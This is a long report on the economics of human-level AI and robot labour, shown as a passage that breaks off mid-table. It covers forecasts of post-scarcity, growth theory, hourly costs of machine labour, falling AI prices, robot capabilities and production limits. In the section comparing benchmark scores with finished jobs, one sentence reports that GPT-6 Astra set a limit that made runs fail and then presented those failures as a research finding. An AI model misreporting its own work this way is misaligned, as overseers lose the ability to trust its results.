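# The economic and social effects of human-level AI and cheap robot labour, and how to judge forecasts of post-scarcity

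## What is forecast, and the terms needed to judge it

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do any cognitive work a person can do, at a competitive cost. Some researchers and technologists expect it within years or decades, followed by robots that can do all physical work. Machine labour, meaning work done by AI systems, robots or both, would then cut the cost of most goods by orders of magnitude and end material want, a condition usually called post-scarcity. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted as early as 1930 that growth would solve humanity's economic problem within a century, but the recent forecasts depend on full automation, the point at which machines can do all the work, cognitive and physical, needed to produce goods and more machines.

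As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, have proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, and can control simple robots. They still cannot do everything a person does at a desk. Damon Binder (2026) reports trying and failing to hand over a researcher's job to them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

### The forecast as five claims

The forecast is easiest to judge as a chain:

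1. AI does all cognitive work at a competitive cost.
2. AI can control robots, and so can do physical work too.
3. Robots and factories build more robots and factories.
4. Goods become cheaper by orders of magnitude.
5. People at large share in the plenty.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued for the whole chain in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on the robot factories and tentatively estimates that robots could double their numbers in about a year. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates a similar pace from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, predicts "universal high income" and doubts that money will matter at all,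 according to Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*. Musk's Tesla pay package includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots, and Fore adds that Musk has made such predictions for years while pushing back the date.

Many growth economists doubt parts of the chain. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, considers both very fast growth and business as usual possible. He thinks growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the "weak links", the tasks that limit output however well the others are done. (Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work for the AI company Anthropic, which approached him when the article was already in proof.) BusinessToday's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics,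 expects AI to add only about 1.5 percent to GDP over ten years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely.

Technologists and economists remain far apart even with an incentive to find common ground, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Some of the disagreement comes from answering different questions, so Binder and Acemoglu could both turn out to be right. Binder asks what follows once human-level AI exists, while Acemoglu forecasts the next ten years and assumes that AI will manage only simple office and cognitive tasks in that time.

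### How each claim can fail

Each of the five claims can fail even if the earlier ones are true, so someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about a one in three chance.

The opening claim could fail on cost alone, since an AI system might match a good lawyer but need computing that costs more than the lawyer charges. Binder does not expect that to last, because the price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly. On Binder's view, a system that cost as much as human workers when it arrived would cost a fraction of that a year later.

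If human-level AI arrives before capable robots, it would make the purely cognitive part of the economy much more efficient, but the rest would still depend on human physical labour. In a lecture, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, put the cognitive part at 10 to 20 percent of the economy. Binder replies that desk jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move, so an AI able to do every desk job could also operate a machine. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which is fair evidence that competent control matters more than dexterous hands. Davidson and Hadshar also expect machines to take over physical work, but later, because records of how people do it are scarce and expensive to collect. In the meantime, they picture AI directing human workers,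 watching through phone cameras and telling each one what to do next.

Robots could also be good workers but fail to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar describe machines in many factories making parts for one another, so that the whole array reproduces even though no single robot copies itself. A gap anywhere in that loop therefore matters. If robots could do everything except one step in making their own chips, the number of people trained for that step would limit the number of robots. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Matt Clancy and Besiroglu argue over this kind of case, which Clancy compares to an assembly line where the slowest worker sets the pace. Governments might also ban this kind of production. Davidson and Hadshar say that none of their phases is inevitable, since people may choose to stop. Binder doubts that a ban would hold, because an automated economy could grow up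 almost anywhere and a country that allowed it would collect the profits.

Even if machines can build more machines, goods may not become cheap for a while. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers. Whether goods then become cheap depends largely on what the machines make. An economy growing as fast as it can produces machinery, materials, energy and factories, leaving little capacity for consumer goods such as kitchens and clothes.

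Last, goods could become very cheap and many people could still be poor. Korinek points out that a worker's position depends on how fast prices fall compared with wages, and expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, which food production uses heavily. Shulman is much less worried, and told 80,000 Hours that governments already redistribute a large part of national output, so if total wealth rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and they kept doing so, people would on average be hundreds of times richer. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that governments keep redistributing, and Binder gives a reason they might not. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, while rulers who live off oil wells can ignore their people, and Binder writes that full automation could make every state a petrostate. Shulman's case explicitly requires that citizens keep some political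 influence or that those in charge are willing to share, so the disagreement is almost entirely about politics rather than production.

### The economics of a bakery

A bakery can illustrate a few economic terms that recur in all these arguments. Its oven and mixer are capital, which means produced things used to make other things, and its bakers' hours are labour. If the bakery sells $1,000 of bread a day and pays $400 for flour and power, it has $600 of income. If $360 of that goes to the bakers, the labour share is 60 percent. A country's labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to labour.

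The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the price of machines, and a bakery owner responds by using 5 percent more machinery per hour of labour, the elasticity is about 0.5. When the elasticity is below one, the input that has become more expensive takes a growing share of income, because the owner cannot easily do without it. Above one, the owner switches away from that input so heavily that its share shrinks. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the elasticity between capital and labour in today's economy at no higher than one, and *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. Because machines do not easily replace labour,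 two centuries of better machines have not made workers dispensable.

A robot that could do everything a baker does would change the number itself. Leaving flour aside, the day's output would become a plain sum:

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the number of robots, L is the number of bakers, and A and B are the loaves that each robot and each baker makes in a day. If A and B are both 200, labour earns half the income in a shop with two bakers and two robots. With two bakers and 98 robots, the shop makes 20,000 loaves and the labour share is 2 percent. The bakers still make 400 loaves and, in this simplest case, still earn what those loaves are worth, so the labour share can collapse without wages falling. Trammell and Korinek find that after full automation wages could rise or fall, while the labour share falls in almost every case.

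Robots can bake bread and build ovens, but they cannot add land to the square. Land in a given place is a fixed input, meaning something production needs that nobody can make more of. If customers will buy only on that square, the hundredth robot adds very little and the landlord ends up with most of the income. Trammell and Korinek get the same result for a whole economy with a fixed input that is hard to replace. They do not expect natural resources to have this effect soon, because these account for under 5 percent of income today and that share is not noticeably rising.

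### Output, GDP and welfare

There are at least three measures of how much richer such an economy would be, and they normally rise and fall together. Physical output is the quantity of things made, in units such as tons, kilowatt-hours and loaves. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for general price changes. Welfare is how well off people are.

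When all prices fall in step, the sums are simple. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once suggested that the price of everything might halve every two years; Korinek notes that this is the same as saying that the economy grows by about 41 percent a year. The trouble starts when some prices collapse and others don't. Statisticians calculate growth in real consumption by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending:

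g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where s is a good's share of spending and g its growth rate. If households spend half their money on bread, 10 percent more bread adds 5 percent to real consumption. If bread has become so cheap that it takes 1 percent of their money, the same 10 percent adds a tenth of 1 percent. A good can race towards infinite supply and drop out of the growth figures on the way.

Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that real GDP growth can fail to reflect abundance, and can even fall when people become better off. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free in any quantity a reader could want, but this huge increase in supply had no effect on growth because people moved their spending to new books. In another of Trammell's examples, food is the only good and its supply grows 5 percent a year, until someone invents the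 string quartet, whose supply grows 1 percent a year. As food gets cheaper, people spend more and more of their income on music, and real GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. They are still better off than they would have been without the invention, because they have just as much food and music too.

Binder avoids the problem by counting physical output, arguing that military power, jobs and material abundance depend on how much gets built. That is reasonable for an argument about industry, but physical output doesn't measure welfare either, because factories that build factories add to output without feeding anyone. Trammell gives the example of turning the oceans into orange juice, which would add enormously to physical output but would hardly count as an economic explosion. The two approaches can also give forecasts that only seem to conflict. Trammell thinks full automation will probably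 happen, but gives about even odds that real GDP growth never exceeds ten times its present rate. Someone could accept both that and Binder's yearly doubling of physical output.

### Three senses of post-scarcity

People may mean different things by post-scarcity. In the most modest sense, everyone has food, shelter, basic health care and everyday goods without a struggle. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh uses the term this way in a newspaper column, and adds that money would still matter, since people with all of that may want a larger house than their neighbour's. In a stronger sense, most goods are nearly free. Binder expects roughly this of manufactured goods once machines make everything, including more machines. In the literal sense, nothing is scarce. Musk comes close to this when he talks of more goods and services than people could consume, and of robots that will build a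 castle for anyone who wants one.

Korinek objects to the word "post-scarcity". Economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, and abundance would lower prices without eliminating them. People would still have to compare prices with their incomes, so Korinek prefers "material abundance". Korinek also suggests that people in 1800 would have found it inconceivable that their descendants would be 20 times richer. Living standards in the advanced economies have risen about that much since before the Industrial Revolution, yet few people there feel that they live beyond scarcity.

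From here on, post-scarcity means a condition in which basic needs, and much beyond them, can be met with almost no human work. Some things would still be scarce, such as hills with a good view, because their supply is fixed.

### A forecast to test

General talk of abundance is hard to check, so this report uses a specific test forecast: **within 15 years of full automation, the average household consumes 100 times what it does today.** The forecast was invented for this report, though it is at the low end of the hundredfold to thousandfold rise in wealth that Shulman talks about.

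A hundredfold rise in 15 years means growth of about 36 percent a year, or a doubling every two years and three months. The twentyfold rise since before the Industrial Revolution took about two and a half centuries. Moll and Imas think growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is reasonable for the coming decade or so. At that rate consumption would roughly double in 15 years, though the 15 years in the test forecast begin only at full automation.

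"Average" means total consumption divided by the number of households, so a few very rich households could make the forecast true while most people saw little change. The hundredfold rise also has to be in real consumption, spread over better goods, new goods and many more services, because no household will eat 100 times as much bread. Such a rise is hard to measure, for the reasons Trammell describes.

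Judging the forecast means asking these questions in order. What does an hour of machine labour cost? What can robots do, and how many can industry build? How far would prices fall? How fast could machines that build machines multiply? What work can machines not do? How credible is atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way of building large objects with molecular machines? What happens to wages? Who would receive the output? What would stay scarce, and how would people live?

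## Work out what an hour of machine labour costs

A person's hour already has a price: the wage, plus whatever else the employer pays. A machine's hour takes some working out, because most of the cost falls on the day someone buys the machine. The method is to spread the purchase price over all the hours the machine will work, add what each of those hours costs to run, and divide by the machine's speed relative to a person:

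cost per human-equivalent hour = (P/T + e + m + c + h) / s

P is the purchase price and T is the number of hours the machine works before it wears out or goes out of date. The hourly costs of energy, maintenance, compute and human supervision are e, m, c and h. The speed s is 1 for a machine that works as fast as a person and 0.5 for one that takes twice as long.

T, the total hours a machine works, is easy to overlook. A machine that runs day and night for three years works 26,280 hours. If it runs one shift a day, it works about 6,000 hours, and its purchase price per hour is more than four times as high.

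### Cognitive work, priced from the brain

Human-level AI does not exist yet, so it has no price. One way to estimate its cost is to work out how much computing it would take to match the human brain's abilities, then find out what that much computing costs. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker that later became Coefficient Giving, attempts the first step. It measures computing in FLOP/s, where one FLOP/s is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers each second.

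Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. Carlsmith gave most weight to estimating how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain does, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or one petaFLOP/s, is more likely than not enough, given the right software, but cautioned against putting much confidence in any of these numbers.

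Binder builds a price on that middle figure. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 petaFLOP/s and costs about $275,000. Its share of the data centre's building, cooling, power supply and networking brings the total to about $425,000. The server can then do the work of 30 people around the clock, and since an employee works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, it could replace about 130 employees. If their time costs $30 an hour, the server does $900 of work an hour and pays for itself in just under three weeks. (Binder gives about a week, but that would need workers paid about $85 an hour.)

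Over three years of continuous use, $425,000 comes to about $16 an hour, or 54 cents per human-equivalent hour. Electricity adds about 4 cents, if the server draws 12 kilowatts and power costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting chips at $2.50 an hour each, the rate Binder uses, gives a similar figure of 67 cents per human-equivalent hour.

The cost of an hour is proportional to Carlsmith's estimate. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, an hour costs about half a cent. If it takes 10¹⁷, an hour costs $54, which is more than the worker's $30. The plausible range is therefore too wide to show on its own that the first human-level AI would cost less than human workers.

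Carlsmith warns against using the estimate of the brain's arithmetic alone to judge which real machines would be adequate, because a machine also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), a list of the research group's publications, includes a new index that rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

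### Cognitive work, priced from what AI companies charge

Companies charge for existing AI by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. If a job that takes a person an hour uses a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output, the AI costs $12. Those token counts are made up, and real jobs vary enormously, but anyone can count the tokens for a particular job and redo the sum.

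The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

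The price falls fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at 66 percent a quarter, and the fall slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first companies to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall is a shrinking profit margin, which cannot shrink for ever. Cheaper hardware explains little of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, so better software, smaller models and thinner margins must account for the remaining fall, which is nearly ninefold a year.

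Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and only 3.2-fold on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index closer to an official price index, using posted prices from across the market and adjusting for quality. On that index, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

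Zhu's result and Roodman and Bye's can both be right because they measure different things. Zhu's index follows the market as a whole, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that is good enough at each moment. A buyer with a fixed task who keeps switching models gets something nearer the 13-fold fall. The difference matters for Binder's expectation that human-level AI would cost a fraction of a worker's wage within a year of matching it. If the cost starts at $30 an hour, a 13-fold fall brings it to about $2.30 a year later, while a 40 percent fall brings it to $18.

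### A benchmark score and a finished job

GPQA questions are multiple choice, and a computer can mark them. Some of the questions may also have leaked into the text companies use to train their models. Zhu found signs consistent with leakage in six of the nine benchmarks where the test was possible. Leaving out those six roughly halved the estimated price fall under two of three statistical treatments.

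In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would mark an employee's. The best two models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, and every piece of work would have needed revision or been thrown away. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published three weeks later, reported that none of six models, including newer versions of both leaders, met the employee standard. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI manages much shorter tasks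 in everyday work than forecasts based on benchmarks imply.

So someone has to check the work and fix it, and that person's time counts towards the cost. If the $12 job also needs 20 minutes of checking by a worker who costs $30 an hour, the total is $22. If the price of AI then falls 13-fold in a year, the AI's part costs 92 cents and the whole job costs about $11. After a second year of the same decline, the job still costs about $10, because the checking costs $10 however cheap the AI becomes.

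Zhu looked for a fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task and could not establish one. This is weak evidence against a fall, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that matter most for Epoch's estimate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make it look cheaper relative to people than it is on a normal mix of work.

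The cost of checking could also disappear quite suddenly. Hong and colleagues had to drop a chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Human-level AI would by definition be this reliable on every cognitive task, so checkers are mainly a cost in the years before it arrives.

### Physical work

Binder considers a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock. Over three years of continuous work, the purchase price comes to $1.14 an hour.

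This assumes a cheap robot that never stops and works as fast as a person. A more cautious buyer might assume a price of $100,000, half human speed, and 5,000 working hours a year. Over three years, the purchase price then comes to $6.67 for each hour the robot works. Because the robot takes two hours to do what a person does in one, that is $13.33 per human-equivalent hour.

Neither figure includes running costs. *CostNav* (2025), a test of what self-navigating robots cost to operate, cites an estimate that yearly maintenance is 10 to 20 percent of the purchase price for ordinary service robots, and higher for humanoids that need a specialist technician. It assumes that a fleet supervisor earns $24 an hour. The table uses that wage and sets yearly maintenance at 10 percent for the cheaper robot and 20 percent for the more expensive one. It also assumes that each supervisor looks after 20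 of the cheaper robots or five of the more expensive ones, that a robot draws one kilowatt at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and that its AI costs 54 cents an hour, as in the brain calculation.

| Cost for each hour the robot works | $30,000 robot, 8,760 hours a year | $100,000 robot, 5,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price over three years | $1.14 | $6.67 |
| Maintenance | $0.34 | $4.00 |
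| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Compute | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| Supervision | $1.20 | $4.80 |
| Total | $3.32 | $16.11 |
| Speed relative to a person | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Cost per human-equivalent hour** | **$3.32** | **$32.22** |

The cheaper robot costs about a ninth as much as the worker, and the more expensive one costs slightly more than the worker. Running costs make up about two thirds of the total for the cheaper robot and more than half for the other, so a forecast that quotes only the purchase price leaves out most of the cost. Doubling the more expensive robot's speed would reduce its cost to about $16 per human-equivalent hour, while removing its supervisor would reduce it only to about $23. The $30 wage understates what a worker costs, because employers also pay for benefits, management and safety.

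### Robot prices, now and later

Humanoid robots are already on sale at prices below those in the table, but they cannot yet do a human worker's job. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Binder's $30,000 figure is based on an analogy with cars, which use similar parts, and assumes that robots will be made in similar numbers.

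Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, and they use $100,000 in their calculation. They multiply a manual worker's pay of $40,000 a year by three for longer hours and by two for better work, which gives $240,000 of output a year. Their robot pays for itself in five months rather than six weeks, almost entirely because it costs more.

How far the price will fall depends on the learning curve, the tendency of costs to drop by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. In the estimates Davidson and Hadshar collected, costs halve after about three doublings in the economy as a whole, two to five for electrical and similar goods, and one to ten for chemicals. For robots, they found only an estimate of one doubling from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data. They say that no trustworthy data on robots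 exist.

The choice of curve changes the answer enormously. They estimate that the world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by spring 2025. If that number rose a thousandfold, a robot that costs $100,000 today would end up at these prices:

| Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost with each doubling | Price after a thousandfold rise in production |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ARK Invest's figure for robots) | 50% | $100 |
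| 3 (whole economy) | 21% | $10,000 |
| 5 (slow end for electrical goods) | 13% | $25,000 |
| 10 (slow end for chemicals) | 7% | $50,000 |

A full-size robot for $100 is not believable, since its motors and battery alone would cost more than that. ARK's curve therefore cannot hold for anything like a thousandfold rise. The other three rows are reasonable guesses, and Binder's $30,000 falls within their range. Even if a robot still costs $10,000 to $50,000 after a vast expansion, its labour will be cheap if it is fast and needs little supervision.

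### Where such estimates go wrong

Fitting a robot into a job can cost far more than the robot itself. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the accounts of a real project in which IBM engineers built a forecasting system for a client. The system cost $1,765,000 to set up and $242,840 a year to maintain, most of it pay for engineers and specialists. Over three years that averages about $830,000 a year, the wages of 14 full-time workers at $30 an hour. If the system replaced only five people, it would lose money even if the computing were free. Setup and maintenance costs like these are a large part of what automation costs today, but they should become a smaller barrier later, because a firm can spread them over many identical sites and human-level AI would take over much of the engineering.

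Cost estimates also often leave out failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, recommends counting the cost per successful completion, including failed attempts, support and a share of the training costs. If the cheaper robot in the table fails one time in four, its cost rises from $3.32 to $4.43 per successful human-equivalent hour, not counting any damage it causes. The survey also points out that leaving out human effort overstates how autonomous a robot is. If a person steers the robot remotely the whole time, their full wage must be added to the robot's own costs, even if the robot looks independent on video.

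Good figures from actual workplaces are hard to find. *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management* (2025) compares people with remotely steered robots in a simulation of vineyard work. Human workers took 3.77 hours to treat 30 diseased spots, which costs about $60 at Virginia's minimum farm rate of $15.81 an hour. The study gives no matching figure for the robot. No public source had one, and calculating it would have meant guessing the robot's price, working life, maintenance and hours of use. Any precise hourly cost for a robot that few people have yet put to work depends on the same guesses.

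The payback calculation also assumes that the robot's work will keep selling for today's wage of $30 an hour. If robots could do the work for $3 an hour, competition between their owners would push the price down. At $5 an hour, the same $30,000 robot would need 6,000 hours, or about eight months, to earn back its price, and longer once its owner paid the running costs. Early buyers could make large profits, but later buyers would make only moderate ones. The cost per hour is a more reliable number for judging a forecast, because wages affect it mainly through supervision and repairs.

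In a boom, robot prices could also rise before they fall. Davidson and Hadshar's $100,000 figure includes only a normal charge for the factory, which owners might pay off over ten years. If investors wanted to double the number of robots within a year, they would need new factories that paid for themselves in a year, and the factory charge would rise about tenfold.

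## Check what robots can do and how many can be built

The cheaper robot in the cost table works as fast as a person at any job, with one supervisor for every 20 machines. Nobody can buy such a robot yet. How far off it is depends on what robots can do without help, and it will matter sooner if factories can build many of them.

### Why physical work comes later

Playing chess is hard for people and picking up a cup is easy, but the reverse is true for machines. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Ma writes in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* that high-level reasoning needs little computing power, while basic sensing and movement need a great deal. The usual explanation is that evolution refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort.

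Another reason is that records of physical work are scarce, so robot companies have to make their own. Typically someone steers a robot through a task hundreds of times and the company trains a model on the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

The physical world also varies in ways that developers don't foresee. A robot from Fauna Robotics could walk on almost any surface until a rough carpet tripped it, so the staff bought a lot of carpets. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes several such failures, including robots that shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position.

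Robot hardware also improves more slowly than software. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that computing per dollar doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI methods every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run millions of copies straight away, but even with a perfect robot design it would still need years to manufacture the robots.

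### What robots can do now

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested nine general-purpose AI models, each controlling a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted it in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

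The failures mostly fit Moravec's paradox. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus, and all nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without moving a package. But the models put a dish in a dishwasher rack in only five of 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. Seven of the nine models broke a breakable dish at least once, even though the testers had warned them that it was fragile.

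Robots do better at narrower work that developers have trained them for. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and tried it on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid made by Apptronik took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and set them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96 percent of the time in this pilot test.

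If that figure applies to each bracket, the robot would fill a tray of ten correctly only about two times in three, though DeepMind says it corrected gaps on its own. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4 percent to be difficult. DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy at particular tasks and the ability to do many different ones.

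Finer handwork is much less reliable. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's results for the previous version, from July 2026, on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent at screwing one in, and 40 percent at handling a ziplock bag. DeepMind reports that the new version's success rates are 30 to 100 percent higher, depending on the task. Even if the rate for screwing in a bulb has doubled to 72 percent, the robot would still fail more than one time in four.

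### How long robots work without help

A robot can succeed in a demonstration without being reliable enough for paid work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI of what robots could do as of February, separates paid work from laboratory results. Robots already deliver food in several cities and carry goods around warehouses. They also handle objects commercially, but mostly in warehouses, where the owner can arrange the space around them. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and alerts a person in the rare cases it can't manage. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, though an employee has to bring it to the right spot.

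Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time, and possibly 99.9 percent. If a robot picks 300 items an hour and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix, one person could look after two robots at 96 percent reliability, ten at 99 percent and a hundred at 99.9 percent. The supervision cost in the earlier table, with 20 robots per supervisor, therefore assumes that robots doing every kind of work are about as reliable as today's best warehouse robots.

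Speed matters less, because robots can work longer hours than people. In an uncut one-hour video, a humanoid robot made by the company Figure sorted packages with about 95 percent accuracy, at roughly a quarter of an average worker's speed. At that speed, a robot running 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would do about 35 hours of human work a week, nearly a full-time job.

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. A Physical Intelligence robot that unlocked a door turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. Folding laundry and tidying are exceptions, since the company's models can do both in homes they were not trained in.

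### The dispute over dexterity

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks investors in humanoids are wasting their money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that Brooks calls humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that no amount of spending on current training methods will make today's humanoids dexterous, because people handle things largely by feel, while companies train robots mostly on what cameras see. He expects plenty of humanoid robots in 15 years, but thinks they will look like neither today's machines nor people.

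Some evidence now counts against the claim about touch. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had designed a set of hard tasks for humanoids and expected two of them, turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and simple grippers, and the roboticist admitted badly underestimating what those could do. But the robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time across all the tasks, according to Rivière and Denain, and took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Cameras can evidently replace touch on some attempts, but not yet often enough for a paying job.

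Binder doubts that robots need hands as good as ours. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable, and operators have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Binder also expects factories to change, because production takes dexterity today only as a result of being designed for workers with hands. For example, a robot with a drill mounted on its arm does not have to grip one.

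The way companies train robots supports Binder on one point. Before a robot learns a task from recordings, a person has done that task through the same kind of robot, so its hands must be good enough. Better control can also improve results on unchanged hardware. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which an Astra model used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average of $164 in AI processing. After the testers improved the control software, the same model with the same hands succeeded in all ten attempts, in four minutes and for about $13. A person would do it in seconds for a few cents.

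Binder's historical examples are weaker evidence on cost. As Binder says, remote control was worth the trouble only where a person could not go, so those machines never had to compete with human workers. Redesigning a workplace around robots is also harder on a building site, which changes every day, than in a factory, and Binder's automated economy needs a great deal of construction.

Brooks's prediction is about today's robots and training methods. Binder assumes human-level AI, which could notice that a bulb keeps slipping and try another grip. If that assumption holds, robots' poor dexterity seems more likely to delay full automation by some years than to prevent it. Building sites and private homes would probably be among the last places to change.

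### How many robots industry could build

If robots could do most manual jobs tomorrow, there would still be very few of them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate output in 2025 and how quickly it has been growing:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
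| Robot arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière put little trust in that figure, because the trend starts from almost nothing and most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than for work.

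They also worked out which parts would run out first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that sit between a fast, weak motor and a slow, strong joint. Their typical design uses six planetary reducers, the type that carries the load in joints such as the thighs. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if every other customer went without. The same calculation for other parts gives these ceilings:

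| Component | Humanoids a year from all of current supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
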